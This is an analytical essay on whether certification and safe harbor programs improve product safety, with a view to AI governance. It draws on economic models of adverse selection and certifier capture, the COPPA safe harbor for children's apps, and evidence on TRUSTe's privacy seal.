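# Do Certification and Safe Harbor Programs Make AI Products Safer?

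## What a safety seal can tell a buyer

Certification is a statement by a body other than the maker that a product, firm or process meets a stated standard. Buyers mostly see it as a seal on an appliance, website or app, which shows that the maker holds a certificate. They look for seals because they cannot test a kettle's wiring or trace where an app sends their data. Many proposals for governing artificial intelligence would similarly have a private body check an AI product or its developer and award a certificate. In some versions, the law would then treat the developer more leniently. Certifiers have worked in other trades for decades, with mixed results, and economists have a fairly developed theory of when certification fails.

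### The parties and what they exchange

The maker applies for a certificate, and the certifier checks the product, then awards or refuses the certificate. An auditor or assessor does the same kind of checking but may only report what it finds. The buyer sees the seal, and a regulator enforces the laws that apply to the product with or without one. Often a higher body, usually a government agency, accredits the certifiers, which means it approves and supervises them. For website seals, *Why so skeptical?* (Lins, Greulich and colleagues, 2024) describes a check that can involve reviewing security measures, interviewing employees and visiting the premises. Firms usually spend between $2,500 and $75,000 a year on such seals.

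A separate organization may write the standard. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) points out that the International Organization for Standardization wrote ISO 9001, a standard for quality management, but accounting firms such as Deloitte and KPMG sell the certificates. Credit rating agencies, by contrast, write their own scales. A certifier that owns its standard can lower it when business is slow.

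Every certificate also has a scope, meaning the product, version, risks and period it covers. An Energy Star label on a dishwasher, for example, covers electricity use but not leaks. Buyers easily miss these limits. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, observed that web users seem to take a privacy seal as a general sign of good business practice.

Certification programs can give buyers information, and some also offer legal protection through a safe harbor. This is a rule that treats those who follow an approved program or standard as compliant, or shields them from some enforcement or liability. *The Truth About Safe Harbors* (Morse, 2025) stresses that such a rule establishes only that particular facts comply with the law and bring no penalty. It does not determine whether anyone else complies. For example, an American employer who checks a new hire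 against the federal E-Verify database faces no penalty if the worker later turns out to be ineligible. An employer who checks papers some other way has broken no law but lacks that assurance.

### How much a seal should change a buyer's mind

Before seeing any seal, a buyer has some rough idea of how many products of a given kind are unsafe. Bayes' rule gives the figure the buyer should hold after seeing one:

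P(unsafe | seal) = P(seal | unsafe) × P(unsafe) ÷ [P(seal | unsafe) × P(unsafe) + P(seal | safe) × P(safe)]

P(unsafe | seal) is the probability that a product with a seal is unsafe, and P(seal | unsafe) is the probability that an unsafe product gets a seal. People often confuse the two, but they can differ greatly.

In a hypothetical market of 1,000 products, 200 are unsafe. In one scenario, makers submit every product for certification, and a careful certifier passes 95% of the safe products and 10% of the unsafe ones. In the other, a careless certifier passes every product it receives, but makers submit 60% of the unsafe products and only 30% of the safe ones.

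| | Careful certifier, everyone applies | Careless certifier, unsafe makers keener |
|---|---|---|
| Safe products with a seal | 760 | 240 |
| Unsafe products with a seal | 20 | 120 |
| Unsafe share of sealed products | 2.6% | 33% |
| Unsafe share of the rest | 82% | 12.5% |

Buyers would do better to avoid products with the careless certifier's seal than to trust it. Worse firms are more likely to seek a seal, so the seal marks worse products, a problem called adverse selection. This may happen because a firm with something to hide may gain much more from a seal than a firm that already has a good reputation. Edelman found this pattern among websites that carried the TRUSTe privacy seal.

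Edelman also worked out that a seal raises a rational buyer's confidence only if safe products are more likely to get it than unsafe ones. Since a product gets a seal when its maker applies and the certifier then passes it, a good check can make up for a bad pool of applicants. With the second set of applicants, the careful certifier seals 228 safe products and 12 unsafe ones, an unsafe share of 5%. Even when unsafe makers are twice as likely to apply, the seal stays informative as long as the certifier passes unsafe products less than half as often as safe ones, which is an easy standard to meet. A seal therefore marks worse products only if the certifier hardly checks at all or checks the wrong thing.

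### Safer products, or products made safer

In the careful certifier's column, sealed products are much safer than the others, but certification has not made any product safer. The market still has 200 unsafe products, the same number as before. The difference is entirely a selection effect, because safer firms are more likely to apply for certification or to pass.

Certification has a treatment effect when going through it makes the products themselves safer. Suppose that 90 of the 180 unsafe products that failed the careful check are repaired and pass at the second attempt. The number of unsafe products on the market falls from 200 to 110, but the unsafe share of sealed products barely moves, from 2.6% to 2.3%. The comparison between sealed and unsealed products that certifiers like to advertise can therefore miss nearly all of the good a program does, and it can just as easily suggest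 a benefit where there is none.

Measuring selection and measuring treatment require different data. Selection shows up in records from before anyone applied: if future applicants already had fewer accidents than their competitors, the seal is marking firms that were already safer. Measuring treatment requires following both groups over time. If accidents at certified firms fall from 30 to 24 a year while those at similar uncertified firms fall from 20 to 18, certification might account for 4 of the 6 fewer accidents, even though the certified firms still have more of them. This comparison can mislead, because firms may apply after an unusually bad year and would have improved anyway, or they may apply during an overhaul that a new manager had already ordered. The most reliable evidence comes from a lottery that decides which applicants get certified first, but hardly any program runs one.

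Certification is least reliable as a sign of actual safety when the standard only requires a firm to adopt certain procedures. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) noted in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* that it was largely unknown whether certification to one such workplace safety standard indicated better safety. Firms can treat such a standard as box-ticking, writing the manuals, holding the meetings and passing the inspection without reducing the risk it is meant to reduce.

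A parent choosing between two toys needs only the selection effect, but a regulator who wants fewer injuries needs the treatment effect unless the law bars uncertified products from sale. In that case the selection effect is enough, because the products that fail leave the market, although in the example 40 safe products leave too.

### Why a certifier might not look hard

Most certifiers work under a client-pays model, in which the firm being checked chooses and pays its certifier. Edelman points out that, in the short run, a certifier earns a fee for certifying a site and nothing for refusing it, and that a stricter standard discourages both renewals and new applicants. Even without a bribe, an assessor who knows that the client can switch certifiers next year has reason enough to read an ambiguous result generously. Economists use the term "capture" when a certifier or regulator comes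 to serve the firms it is meant to check.

An obvious fix is to charge a flat fee in advance, whatever the result. The certifier then earns no more from a client by passing it, though it may still hope to keep the client's business. Flat fees may also leave buyers with less information. In the model in *The irrelevance of fee structures for certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023), a profit-seeking certifier restricted to flat fees discloses less, because makers of poor products will not pay the full fee for a certificate that exposes them. The certifier keeps their business by grouping their products with better ones.

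In theory, a certifier can make money while telling buyers almost nothing. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that in a class of markets, a certifier without competitors does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard, and that it can still take a large share of the gains from trade. *Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) gives a simpler version in which the certificate contains no information. Suppose products are worth anywhere from 0 to 100 to a buyer, spread evenly, and only the makers know what each one is worth. Without a certifier, every product sells for the average, 50. Now a certifier offers an empty certificate for 50. If buyers assume that a product without one is the worst on the market, it sells for nothing, so practically every maker buys the certificate. Certified products then sell for 50,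 because nearly all products are certified and the average has not changed. The certifier collects the whole sale price, although buyers have learned nothing about quality.

That result assumes that buyers think the worst of any product without a seal, and few people shop for apps that way. But even without that assumption, makers will pay to avoid being the one without a certificate, whether or not the test behind it is any good. Celik and Strausz also consider a certifier that can run real tests at no cost, and find that it still rations them. Makers of good products gain most from an accurate test, so if the certifier sells accurate tests cheaply to makers of doubtful products, makers of good ones will want the cheap contract too. Celik and Strausz conclude that regulators should worry less about whether makers reveal what they already know and more about whether anyone generates new test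 data.

A pass/fail seal is not by itself a sign of laxity, because there can be decent reasons for coarse grades. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) note in *Coarse Grades* that Underwriters Laboratory typically keeps exact test results confidential. Asseyer and Weksler show that a less precise certificate may give buyers more information overall, because the certifier charges less for it and more makers buy it. Pollrich and Wagner (2013) add in *Informational opacity and honest certification* that when certificates differ less in value, makers will pay smaller bribes for a better one.

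Having buyers pay for certification does not obviously help either. When makers seek certification, Stahl and Strausz (2017) point out, buyers can also learn from a missing certificate. In their model, a certifier that sells to buyers profits from buyers' uncertainty, so it sets its price to keep the market as opaque as possible. Another option is payment by a third party, which an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat has tried.

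### When fear for its name keeps a certifier honest

The standard defence of the client-pays model is that a certifier lives by its reputation. Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, worked out how strong that reputation has to be. New makers arrive one after another, each with a product of quality between 0 and 1. An honest certifier charges a fee p and spends c on each test. It could instead sell a false top grade for a bribe, but buyers discover the true quality once they use the product, and after one lie they never believe that certifier again. Honesty holds if

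[δ ÷ (1 − δ)] × (1 − 2p)(p − c) ≥ λ(1 − p)

The left side is the profit from all future honest work, where δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the certifier values income from the next maker relative to income today. The right side is the most tempting bribe. A poor product sells for p without a certificate and for 1 with a false top grade, so its maker will pay up to the difference. λ is the fraction of the bribe's value that reaches the certifier, which may be low if the bribe has to take a form such as a consulting contract.

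If testing costs nothing and the certifier receives the full value of any bribe, it earns the most by charging a fee of 0.25. Half of all makers then seek certification, the certifier earns an average of 0.125 per arriving maker, and the bribe is worth 0.75. For refusing the bribe to be worthwhile, the certifier's future profits must therefore be worth at least six times its average profit per maker. An established certifier with steady business could easily meet that condition, but one that has few clients or expects to leave the business soon could not.

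Certification fees have to be high, sometimes higher than a monopolist would choose, because a certifier with thin margins has little to lose by being dishonest. Competition also weakens each certifier's reason to stay honest by dividing up future work, and in Strausz's model price competition leaves only one certifier. Lizzeri finds that competition can lead to full disclosure, but he studies how much a certifier chooses to reveal, while Strausz studies whether what it reveals is true. A regulator who licenses a dozen rival certifiers could well get more disclosure that is less trustworthy.

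The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after it falsely certified Enron's accounts, so losing its reputation can hurt a certifier as badly as the model assumes. Strausz takes the rarity of such documented cases as a sign that certifiers generally resist the temptation to certify falsely. The cases may also be rare because few people find out, but the model excludes that possibility by assuming that buyers always learn the truth after one purchase. That assumption is reasonable for a film review, but much less so for a privacy promise, where the buyer may never learn who obtained the data, or for a rare failure that shows up in one product in ten thousand. By the same logic, if buyers caught only one false certificate in ten, the certifier's future work would have to be worth about ten times as much to keep it honest.

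A reputation for accuracy can hurt a certifier's business. Bouvard and Levy (2013), in *Two-sided reputation in certification markets*, find that it attracts makers of good products but sometimes drives away makers of bad ones, who also pay fees. Past a certain point, the certifier's profit falls as its reputation for accuracy improves, so it may earn the most when it is known as only fairly accurate.

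Edelman offers two reasons why a worthless seal might survive, even though buyers should learn to ignore it and makers should then stop paying for it. First, some buyers learn slowly, so they keep trusting the seal because its early members were respectable, even as worse firms join. If so, the average quality of members should decline over time. Second, some buyers never learn, and a seal remains profitable as long as there are enough of them. A seal may also harm the firm that displays it if buyers become suspicious. In an online experiment with 757 people, Lins and colleagues found that scepticism about a web seal made participants mistrust the provider and feel less protected.

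### What legal protection adds

All of this assumes that makers buy certificates to impress buyers, but a safe harbor also gives them protection from enforcement. Suppose a firm puts the chance of an enforcement action at 2% a year and the cost of one at $5 million. Full protection is then worth $100,000 a year to the firm, even if no customer knows about the seal. A firm with worse practices might put the chance at 10% and would pay up to $500,000 a year. Because protection is worth more to firms that are more likely to face enforcement, a safe harbor can produce adverse selection even when every buyer is well informed. Whether it does depends on how strictly the certifier checks.

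A safe harbor could still make products safer. Careless firms that would never pay for a logo may join for the legal protection, and if the certifier then makes them improve, certification improves the products that need it most. Losing legal protection is also a heavier punishment than losing a badge.

Firms will, however, aim to meet the terms of a safe harbor rather than its purpose. The University of Texas School of Law's *Safe Harbors Aren't Safe For All* (2025) recounts Morse's example from Texas. In 2004 the state's education agency told school districts that it would not flag their special-education numbers for audit if those students made up no more than 8.5% of enrolment. The policy did not declare a higher share illegal, but over the next decade the statewide share fell from 11.7% to 8.6%. The agency withdrew the policy in 2017 after a federal reprimand. If an AI developer could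 get protection by passing a fixed list of tests, it would have much the same reason to work on those tests and ignore other risks.

A safe harbor also shifts the power to discipline a certifier from buyers to the agency that approved its program. If clients come for the protection, the certifier can keep most of its income even after buyers lose all faith in the seal, but its clients will leave if the agency withdraws its approval. That threat is credible only if the agency can find out about bad certificates and is willing to withdraw approval, even though every firm in the program would lose its protection at the same time. Buyers who cannot see the harm won't report it, so the agency needs back-checks, in which someone independent repeats a sample of the certifier's work.

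## The COPPA safe harbor and what certified children's apps did

For about 25 years, US law has let private certifiers vouch for the privacy of children's websites and apps, and has given the certifiers' clients some legal protection. The arrangement comes from the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which Congress passed in 1998. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, enforces the act through regulations called the COPPA Rule.

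### What COPPA requires

The Rule, which the FTC issued in 1999, covers online services aimed at children under 13 and any other service whose operator knows it is collecting data from such a child. Operators must notify parents and get their consent before collecting a child's personal information. They must also let parents see and delete that information, and keep it secure. They may not make a child give more information than an activity needs as a condition of taking part.

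Personal information includes contact details, recordings and any location precise enough to identify a street. Since 2013 it has also included persistent identifiers, such as a phone's serial number, which let a company recognise a device across apps. *Won't Somebody Think of the Children?* (Reyes, Wijesekera and colleagues, 2018) explains that an operator may collect these identifiers without consent to support its own "internal operations". That exception covers advertisements chosen to suit the app, but not ones based on a record of the child's behaviour. An outsider who sees a phone send an identifier usually can't tell which kind of advertisement the identifier is for.

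Most privacy problems in children's apps come from code that the developer did not write. Developers add software kits (SDKs) from other companies to show advertisements, count users or report crashes, and these kits send data to the companies that made them. The law firm Keller and Heckman's *New York Attorney General Announces COPPA Settlements* notes that operators are strictly liable for what third parties collect through their services. A developer can therefore break the law without knowing what the kits collect.

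### How a certifier wins approval

Congress told the FTC to give companies incentives to regulate themselves. Under the statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *15 USC 6503*, an operator counts as compliant if it follows guidelines that the FTC has approved after public notice and comment. The FTC has 180 days to act on each application.

Any industry group or other person may apply to run a program. The Rule's text, in eCFR's *Safe harbor programs*, sets three conditions. The program's guidelines must give children substantially the same protection as the Rule, or more. The program must have a mandatory, independent way to assess its members, including a full review of each member's privacy policies, practices and public statements at least once a year. It must also discipline members who break the guidelines, for example by publishing the disciplinary action, compensating consumers or reporting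 repeat offenders to the FTC. A program may instead choose "any other equally effective action", which gives it wide discretion over discipline.

"Independent" here means independent of the member's own staff. The program can do the assessment itself, and the member pays the program. This is the client-pays model, backed by a government agency. The conditions do not require the reviewer to run an app and check what data it sends.

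The FTC seems to read certifiers' guidelines fairly carefully. In 2010 it rejected an applicant called i-SAFE because its guidelines would have protected children less well than COPPA. When iKeepSafe applied in 2014, an advocacy group objected that the draft used "should" where the Rule uses "must", according to Next TV's *CDD Takes Issue With iKeepSafe*. The group also complained that iKeepSafe planned to hand the assessments to another company without showing that either was qualified. iKeepSafe later won approval. In 2018 the FTC required another program to revise its proposed changes after advocates complained that the changes would weaken children's privacy. But the FTC can't judge a certifier's inspections by reading its guidelines.

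Approvals came slowly. Long, in *COPPA Turns One*, reported the second in April 2001, a year after the Rule took effect, and PRIVO (Privacy Vaults Online) followed in 2004. By early 2014 the law firm ZwillGen counted six:

- Aristotle, whose program goes by the name Integrity
- the Children's Advertising Review Unit (CARU), part of the Better Business Bureau network
- the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), which also gives video games their age ratings
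- TRUSTe
- PRIVO
- kidSAFE

iKeepSafe became the seventh. All seven were still approved in 2018, and the FTC's removal of Aristotle in 2021 left six.

### What the protection is worth

The safe harbor's legal guarantee is narrow. The Rule treats a member as compliant only if it follows its program's guidelines, which must be about as strict as the Rule itself, so a firm that qualifies would nearly always have complied anyway. The benefit is certainty where the Rule is vague. For instance, programs may approve members' methods of getting parental consent, so a member can know whether its method is good enough.

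A member that breaks the guidelines loses the guarantee, and the FTC may investigate and sue it like any other company. But the FTC first considers the firm's history in the program, whether it has fixed the problem and whether the program has disciplined it. When the FTC approved kidSAFE in 2014, it said that members would "in most circumstances" face their program's own procedures instead of a formal investigation. The safe harbor is therefore valuable mainly because the FTC is less likely to act against members that break the guidelines, and the programs advertise this. kidSAFE's *FTC Approved COPPA Safe Harbor* tells prospective clients that certification "helps shield them from the threat of FTC fines and enforcement".

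State attorneys general can also enforce COPPA. In 2016, New York's attorney general announced settlements with four companies whose children's sites had let outside firms track visitors. Viacom paid $500,000, Mattel $250,000 and JumpStart Games $85,000. Hasbro paid nothing, which the attorney general's office explained by saying that it belonged to an FTC-approved program, though one with some problems, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New York cracks down on toymakers tracking children online* (2016). Hasbro had also failed to disclose details of an advertising program on its Nerf website, UPI (2016) reported. All four companies had to start scanning their sites for trackers, but Keller and Heckman note that only the three that paid also had to file periodic reports.

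Judging by what the others paid, Hasbro's membership saved it tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, even though its certificate was wrong. Its certifier, TRUSTe, later paid its own penalty to New York. The argument for leniency toward a company that paid an approved expert to check its site and relied on the result is reasonable, but it is weaker when the company hasn't told the expert everything.

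It is unclear whether the FTC itself has ever fined a service that held a certificate at the time, partly because no program had to publish a list of its members until 2025. The nearest candidate is Disney, which had many of its websites in PRIVO's program in 2019 and agreed in 2025 to pay $10 million for mislabelling children's videos on YouTube. According to ZwillGen's summary of the FTC's complaint, YouTube had told Disney about the problem in June 2020. But Disney may have left the program by then, and a seal on its own websites would not obviously cover its YouTube channels.

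In 2020 the FTC also acted against Miniclip, a Swiss game developer that claimed to belong to CARU's program until mid-2019, although CARU had expelled it in 2015. *Oversight, transparency of COPPA safe harbors debated*, an article from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, reports that the settlement carried no fine and dealt only with the false claim. The public never learned why CARU expelled Miniclip. Angela Campbell, a law professor at Georgetown, asked why the FTC had not also pursued the conduct that led to the expulsion. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, warned that if the agency learns of expulsions late, the five-year limit on seeking penalties may run out before it can act.

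Companies outside the programs had little to fear either. *Comments of Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood* (2019), a submission from that group, the Center for Digital Democracy and their allies, counted 31 COPPA enforcement actions in 20 years. The FTC (2022) estimated that its consumer protection bureau devotes the equivalent of only 8 to 10 full-time staff to COPPA. The 5,855 children's apps that Reyes and colleagues tested came from 1,889 developers. If 1,000 of those developers were breaking the Rule and the FTC picked its three cases every two years from among them at random, each would face a 0.15% chance of a case each year. Even with a $3 million penalty, the amount Disney's subsidiary Playdom paid in 2011, full protection would be worth only about $4,500 a year to each developer. Counting websites and the developers of less popular apps would lower the figure further, though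 a household name like Disney or Hasbro is a likelier target and should be willing to pay more.

Weak enforcement may explain why so few companies join. Dona Fraser, who ran CARU's program, estimated in 2019 that all seven programs together covered probably less than 10% of the market. That year PRIVO listed 234 children's sites and apps, kidSAFE listed 89, and iKeepSafe listed 51 products. The other four programs did not disclose their numbers. Weak enforcement also makes it hard to guess what kind of company joins, because a firm that pays for a review it could safely skip may be unusually conscientious or may be a large advertiser with more to lose than most.

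### What 237 certified apps sent

For years, nobody outside the FTC could check how well the COPPA safe harbor programs worked. Golob (2015) explained why in *How Safe are Safe Harbors?*, a commentary in the *International Journal of Communication*. The programs' annual reports to the FTC were confidential, and some programs published little or nothing about whom they had certified. Websites also change constantly, so a site that passed review might have different practices two months later. Golob did not try to measure the programs' effectiveness and concluded that even assessing it was a challenge.

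Reyes and colleagues ran the apps themselves, so they didn't need the programs' cooperation. They modified a version of Android to record every time an app read protected data such as the phone's location or contacts. A second tool intercepted everything the app sent over the internet, including most encrypted traffic. Each app ran for ten minutes while software called the Monkey tapped and swiped at random. The researchers then searched the outgoing traffic for the test phone's details, such as its number, coordinates and serial number, including in scrambled forms.

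The Monkey tapped at random, so if its taps could make an app send a child's location, no parent had given verifiable consent. Of the apps that sent personal information, 87% did so at least once before the first touch of the screen. These results are a lower bound, because the Monkey missed 39% of the screens that a human tester found and rarely got past logins or parental gates.

All 5,855 apps came from a section of Google's app store that admits only developers who promise to comply with COPPA. Roughly 57% of the apps appeared to violate COPPA in some way. Reyes and colleagues then looked for certified apps among the free children's apps on Android. Only CARU and kidSAFE published lists of what they had certified, so the researchers searched the web for seals, for verification pages and for privacy policies that named a certifier, and found 237 certified apps.

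| Program | Apps tested | Sent location or contact data | Sent data unencrypted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARU | 66 | 1 (1.5%) | 25 (37.9%) |
| PRIVO | 57 | 7 (12.3%) | 23 (40.4%) |
| ESRB | 43 | 1 (2.3%) | 12 (27.9%) |
| kidSAFE | 42 | 4 (9.5%) | 6 (14.3%) |
| TRUSTe | 24 | 10 (41.7%) | 11 (45.8%) |
| iKeepSafe | 4 | 1 (25%) | 0 |
| Aristotle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All certified apps | 237 | 24 (10.1%) | 77 (32.5%) |
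| All children's apps | 5,855 | 4.8% | 40.0% |

Certified apps were twice as likely as children's apps in general to send out location or contact data without consent, so a seal should have made parents who knew these figures slightly more worried.

That result depends heavily on TRUSTe, whose 24 apps came from just seven companies. Without them, 14 of the remaining 213 certified apps sent such data, compared with about ten expected at the general rate, and a gap of four apps could easily be chance. The other programs also differ from one another. CARU and ESRB together had 2 such apps out of 109, compared with five expected at the general rate, while PRIVO and kidSAFE had 11 out of 99. These numbers are small, and a developer tends to reuse the same code in all its apps, so a single careless client could account for most of a program's bad results. In the wider group, one uncertified developer,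 Tiny Lab, sent children's GPS coordinates to advertisers from 81 of its 82 tested apps, almost half of all the apps that did this.

The gap is wider for advertising and harder to attribute to one certifier. Several SDK makers forbid the use of their products in children's apps, often because they use the data to profile people. Of the certified apps, 78 (32.9%) sent identifiers to at least one of these companies, compared with 18.8% of all the apps. Some of this may be harmless, since 29 of the certified apps sent identifiers to Crashlytics, which makes a crash-reporting tool. But 31 certified apps (13%) sent them to MoPub, an advertising company whose privacy policy allowed it to infer users' interests from their activity. MoPub appeared in only 2.5% of all the apps. Perhaps certified apps tend to come from larger companies that make more money from advertising. If so, the programs were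 certifying companies with more reason than most to collect data, and were not stopping them from collecting it.

Certified apps did somewhat better on encryption than children's apps in general. Of all 237 certified apps, 32.5% sent data unencrypted, compared with 40.0% of all children's apps. Reyes and colleagues report a higher figure for certified apps, 49.4%, because they leave out those that sent no identifiers.

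The study has other limits, most of which Reyes and colleagues acknowledge. They found potential violations, and some of the apps may have qualified for exemptions that outsiders cannot see. The sample includes only the 237 apps whose certificates could be found through a web search. All are free Android apps from before mid-2018, so the results provide little evidence about websites or paid apps. They also compared certified apps with the whole set of apps rather than with uncertified apps of similar size and type.

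Most importantly, the study tested certified apps only after certification. Suppose that 60 of the 237 had been leaking location or contact data when they applied, and that the certifiers made 36 of them stop. Reyes and colleagues would still have found 24 offenders and a rate twice the average. They would have found the same if only 24 had been leaking and the certifiers had fixed none. The study therefore helps show how far parents could rely on a seal, but it provides almost no evidence of whether certification changed the apps. Golob's commentary does not measure that effect either. Reyes and colleagues' remark that industry self-regulation "appears to be ineffective" goes further than their comparison allows.

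### Lenient certifiers or useful ones

The advocacy group Public Knowledge argues that the programs compete by being lenient. If every approved seal brings the same legal protection, a company will choose the program that requires the least, and programs that want clients will lower their requirements. Some programs or their affiliates also sell consulting, which gives them another reason not to fail a client.

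The FTC limits this competition by setting a minimum standard, so a program can't attract clients with guidelines weaker than the Rule. Most have copied the Rule's requirements. Programs can still compete on how thoroughly they check members and how they respond to problems, and the outside evidence on this is discouraging. Chopra's staff reviewed the programs' files and found that few programs had disciplined or suspended anyone, and that many had received few or no complaints from parents. The Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood and the Center for Digital Democracy knew of no case in which a program had publicly reported action against a member.

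Parents were in a poor position to complain, so the small number of complaints is weak evidence that members behaved well. In 2019 the advocates tried to find out whether the website for Disney's *Frozen* films was certified. The home page had no seal, so they had to scroll to the bottom, open the children's privacy policy, click on the PRIVO seal there and look through a gallery of more than 75 services. Even a parent who did all this could not have seen where the site sent a child's data, so a certifier's fear for its reputation is unlikely to have kept it honest here.

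There is less evidence that companies favored the laxest program. TRUSTe had by far the worst results in the 2018 study, and its chief executive said it had certified only 20 companies for COPPA. CARU had more apps in the sample than any other program and one of the lowest rates of leaked location and contact data. These figures are weak evidence because CARU published a list of its members, which made them easier to find, but they don't suggest that leniency attracted companies.

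The programs' operators say that critics should look at whether companies fix problems rather than how many are punished. Fraser considers an expulsion a failure, because the purpose is to get companies to comply. She told IAPP that there is usually "a lot of back and forth" over how to fix a problem, and that CARU expels a company only if it insists on a practice that breaks the guidelines. A certifier that worked this way would report few punishments even if it did a great deal of good. Tayloe and Quinn, two executives at PRIVO, made a similar case after a 2021 US Senate hearing at which critics accused the programs of rubber-stamping. They wrote that PRIVO's members spend legal and engineering time fixing faults before they get a certificate, while competitors outside the programs ignore the law and earn more, "knowing regulatory enforcement is exceedingly rare".

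This is a claim about treatment, and it is plausible. Reyes and colleagues suspect that many violations are accidents by developers who misunderstand the SDKs they installed. Some SDKs have a setting that turns off tracking for children, but few developers used it. Of 1,280 children's apps that contained Facebook's SDK, only 75 consistently signaled to Facebook that they were for children. A reviewer who knew about the setting could correct an app in minutes, and the developer's only reason to resist would be the lost advertising income.

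Tayloe and Quinn also criticize the 2018 study, which was still the basis of the critics' case at the hearing. Serge Egelman, who co-wrote it, had testified that certified apps were just as likely as others to break the law. Tayloe and Quinn point out that he had since founded AppCensus, which sells app scans, and so stood to gain from the finding. They write that PRIVO found key problems in the study's method but do not name any. PRIVO itself sells certificates and parental-consent services.

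The programs could have settled much of this themselves. Since 2013 each has had to send the FTC a yearly summary of its assessment results, and a count of the faults found and fixed would come closest to measuring certification's own effect on the apps. Tayloe and Quinn call PRIVO's report transparent and detailed. But when the advocacy groups asked for all the programs' reports, the FTC released redacted documents for 2014 and 2015, and by the end of 2019 it had not answered their request for later years. Outsiders had no way to test the FTC's judgment, in its 2007 report to Congress, that the safe harbor was cost-effective.

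The two sides disagree most sharply about what a review involves. Egelman told the Senate that a developer fills out a questionnaire and the certifier then declares the product compliant. PRIVO denies that its reviews are anything like this. A questionnaire could not have caught the typical fault, because a developer who doesn't know what an SDK sends can answer honestly and still be wrong. Hasbro's certifier missed tracking that Hasbro had not fully disclosed, and New York required regular electronic scanning as a remedy. By then, Reyes and colleagues could test about 1,000 apps a day with eight phones, so they could have run every certified app they found in under six hours.

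## TRUSTe's privacy seal, 1997 to 2017

Apps from TRUSTe's clients did worst in the 2018 tests. By then TRUSTe had been selling privacy seals for two decades. Children's services were a small part of its business, and most of its clients were ordinary commercial websites that bought a general privacy seal. TRUSTe published a list of the certified sites, so outsiders could check how they behaved.

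### A non-profit that lived on fees

TRUSTe began in June 1997 as a California non-profit. Its founders included the technology investor Esther Dyson and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. According to Edelman, the companies behind it wanted private certification as an alternative to the regulation the FTC was threatening. In 1999 the FTC endorsed private seals over a comprehensive privacy law and cited TRUSTe's as an example.

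To get the seal, a site at first needed only a privacy policy, whatever that policy allowed. Later it also had to disclose what it collected and why, and take part in TRUSTe's complaints process, called Watchdog. The fee was up to $7,999 a year. Some of the rules repeated duties sites already had, such as the federal requirement to let people unsubscribe from emails. TRUSTe's terms barred users from relying on its certificates. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, one of TRUSTe's founders, told the FTC in 1999 that it was time to move away from strict self-regulation. Dyson, another founder, later said that TRUSTe lacked the "moral courage" to criticize violations.

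In July 2008 TRUSTe became a for-profit company, with $10 million from the venture capital firms Accel and Baseline. Fran Maier, who ran it at the time, recalled in Xconomy's *The VeriSign of Privacy?* (2011) that she had to threaten to resign to get the change through, but that most clients didn't care. Chris Babel, who became chief executive in 2009, said in AdExchanger's *TRUSTe CEO Babel Discusses The Business Of The Trusted Intermediary* that TRUSTe could not have met the growing demand without venture capital. By 2011 it had 95 employees, and its sales staff had grown from four to 35 in two years. Xconomy reported that Babel promoted the seal by saying that customers tend to buy more from sites that have it.

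TRUSTe's problems began while it was still a non-profit, so the profit motive doesn't explain them. Edelman's data come from January 2006, and the missed reviews that the FTC later acted on began the same year. A non-profit that depends on renewals has much the same reason as a company to keep a doubtful client.

### Edelman's test of 924 certified sites

Edelman took a list of the most popular websites, over 500,000 of them, from a large American internet provider. He judged the sites by ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose robots visited websites and tested them. The robots entered a new email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that came back. They also installed every program a site offered on a separate virtual computer and scanned it for spyware. Other tests looked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to bad sites.

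| Group of sites | Sites | Rated untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe-certified | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Not TRUSTe-certified | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine-certified | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

At the general rate, 23 of TRUSTe's 924 sites would have been untrustworthy. The excess of 27 is far too large to be chance.

Other differences between certified and uncertified sites might still explain the link between the seal and bad ratings, so Edelman ran regressions that controlled for a site's popularity and for whether its address ended in .com, .org or something else. The link weakened but remained strong. He estimated that a site with a 2.5% chance of a bad rating would have about a 4.6% chance if it carried the seal.

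A more serious worry is that TRUSTe's clients tended to run complex commercial sites, while SiteAdvisor can find little fault with a static page that has no forms or downloads. When Edelman kept only sites with downloads or email forms, those with the seal still had worse ratings, but the difference shrank. His coefficients imply that a baseline site had about a 4.7% chance of a bad rating without the seal and 6.9% with it. Complexity therefore explains a good part of the headline gap, and "more than twice as likely" overstates the difference between TRUSTe's clients and comparable sites.

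Edelman also asked whether TRUSTe's membership had got worse over time, as would be expected if buyers trust a seal because of its early members. Using archived lists, he found no untrustworthy sites among the 28 members of January 1998, 1.8% among the 1,467 of January 2000 and 3.4% among the 1,554 of January 2006. This evidence is weaker than it looks because he had no ratings from earlier years and applied recent ones to the old lists. A spammer certified in 1999 that had since gone out of business would probably count as harmless, which makes the early members look better than they were.

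The last of those figures also seems inconsistent with the 5.4% in the table. It implies about 53 bad sites in the whole membership, and 50 of those were on the provider's list of popular sites. Either TRUSTe's roughly 630 less popular members behaved extremely well, or SiteAdvisor had hardly tested them.

### Why BBBOnLine's seal did better

BBBOnLine, the online arm of the Better Business Bureau network, sold a rival privacy seal. Only three of its 287 sites had bad ratings, compared with the seven expected at the general rate. With numbers this small the difference could be luck, and Edelman found no statistically significant effect in any of his regressions. For complex sites, his published table gives a negative coefficient, which means BBBOnLine's members were worse, but he writes that they were better. The minus sign is probably a misprint, because with only three bad sites it would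 imply that only about a tenth of BBBOnLine's members had a download or an email form. It is safe to say that BBBOnLine avoided TRUSTe's problem, but less certain that its seal marked better sites.

TRUSTe and BBBOnLine charged nearly the same, up to $7,000 a year at BBBOnLine, and in both programs the site paid its own certifier. The client-pays model therefore can't explain the difference. What the rules covered can't explain it either, since neither program restricted the downloads, the volume of email or the links that SiteAdvisor tested.

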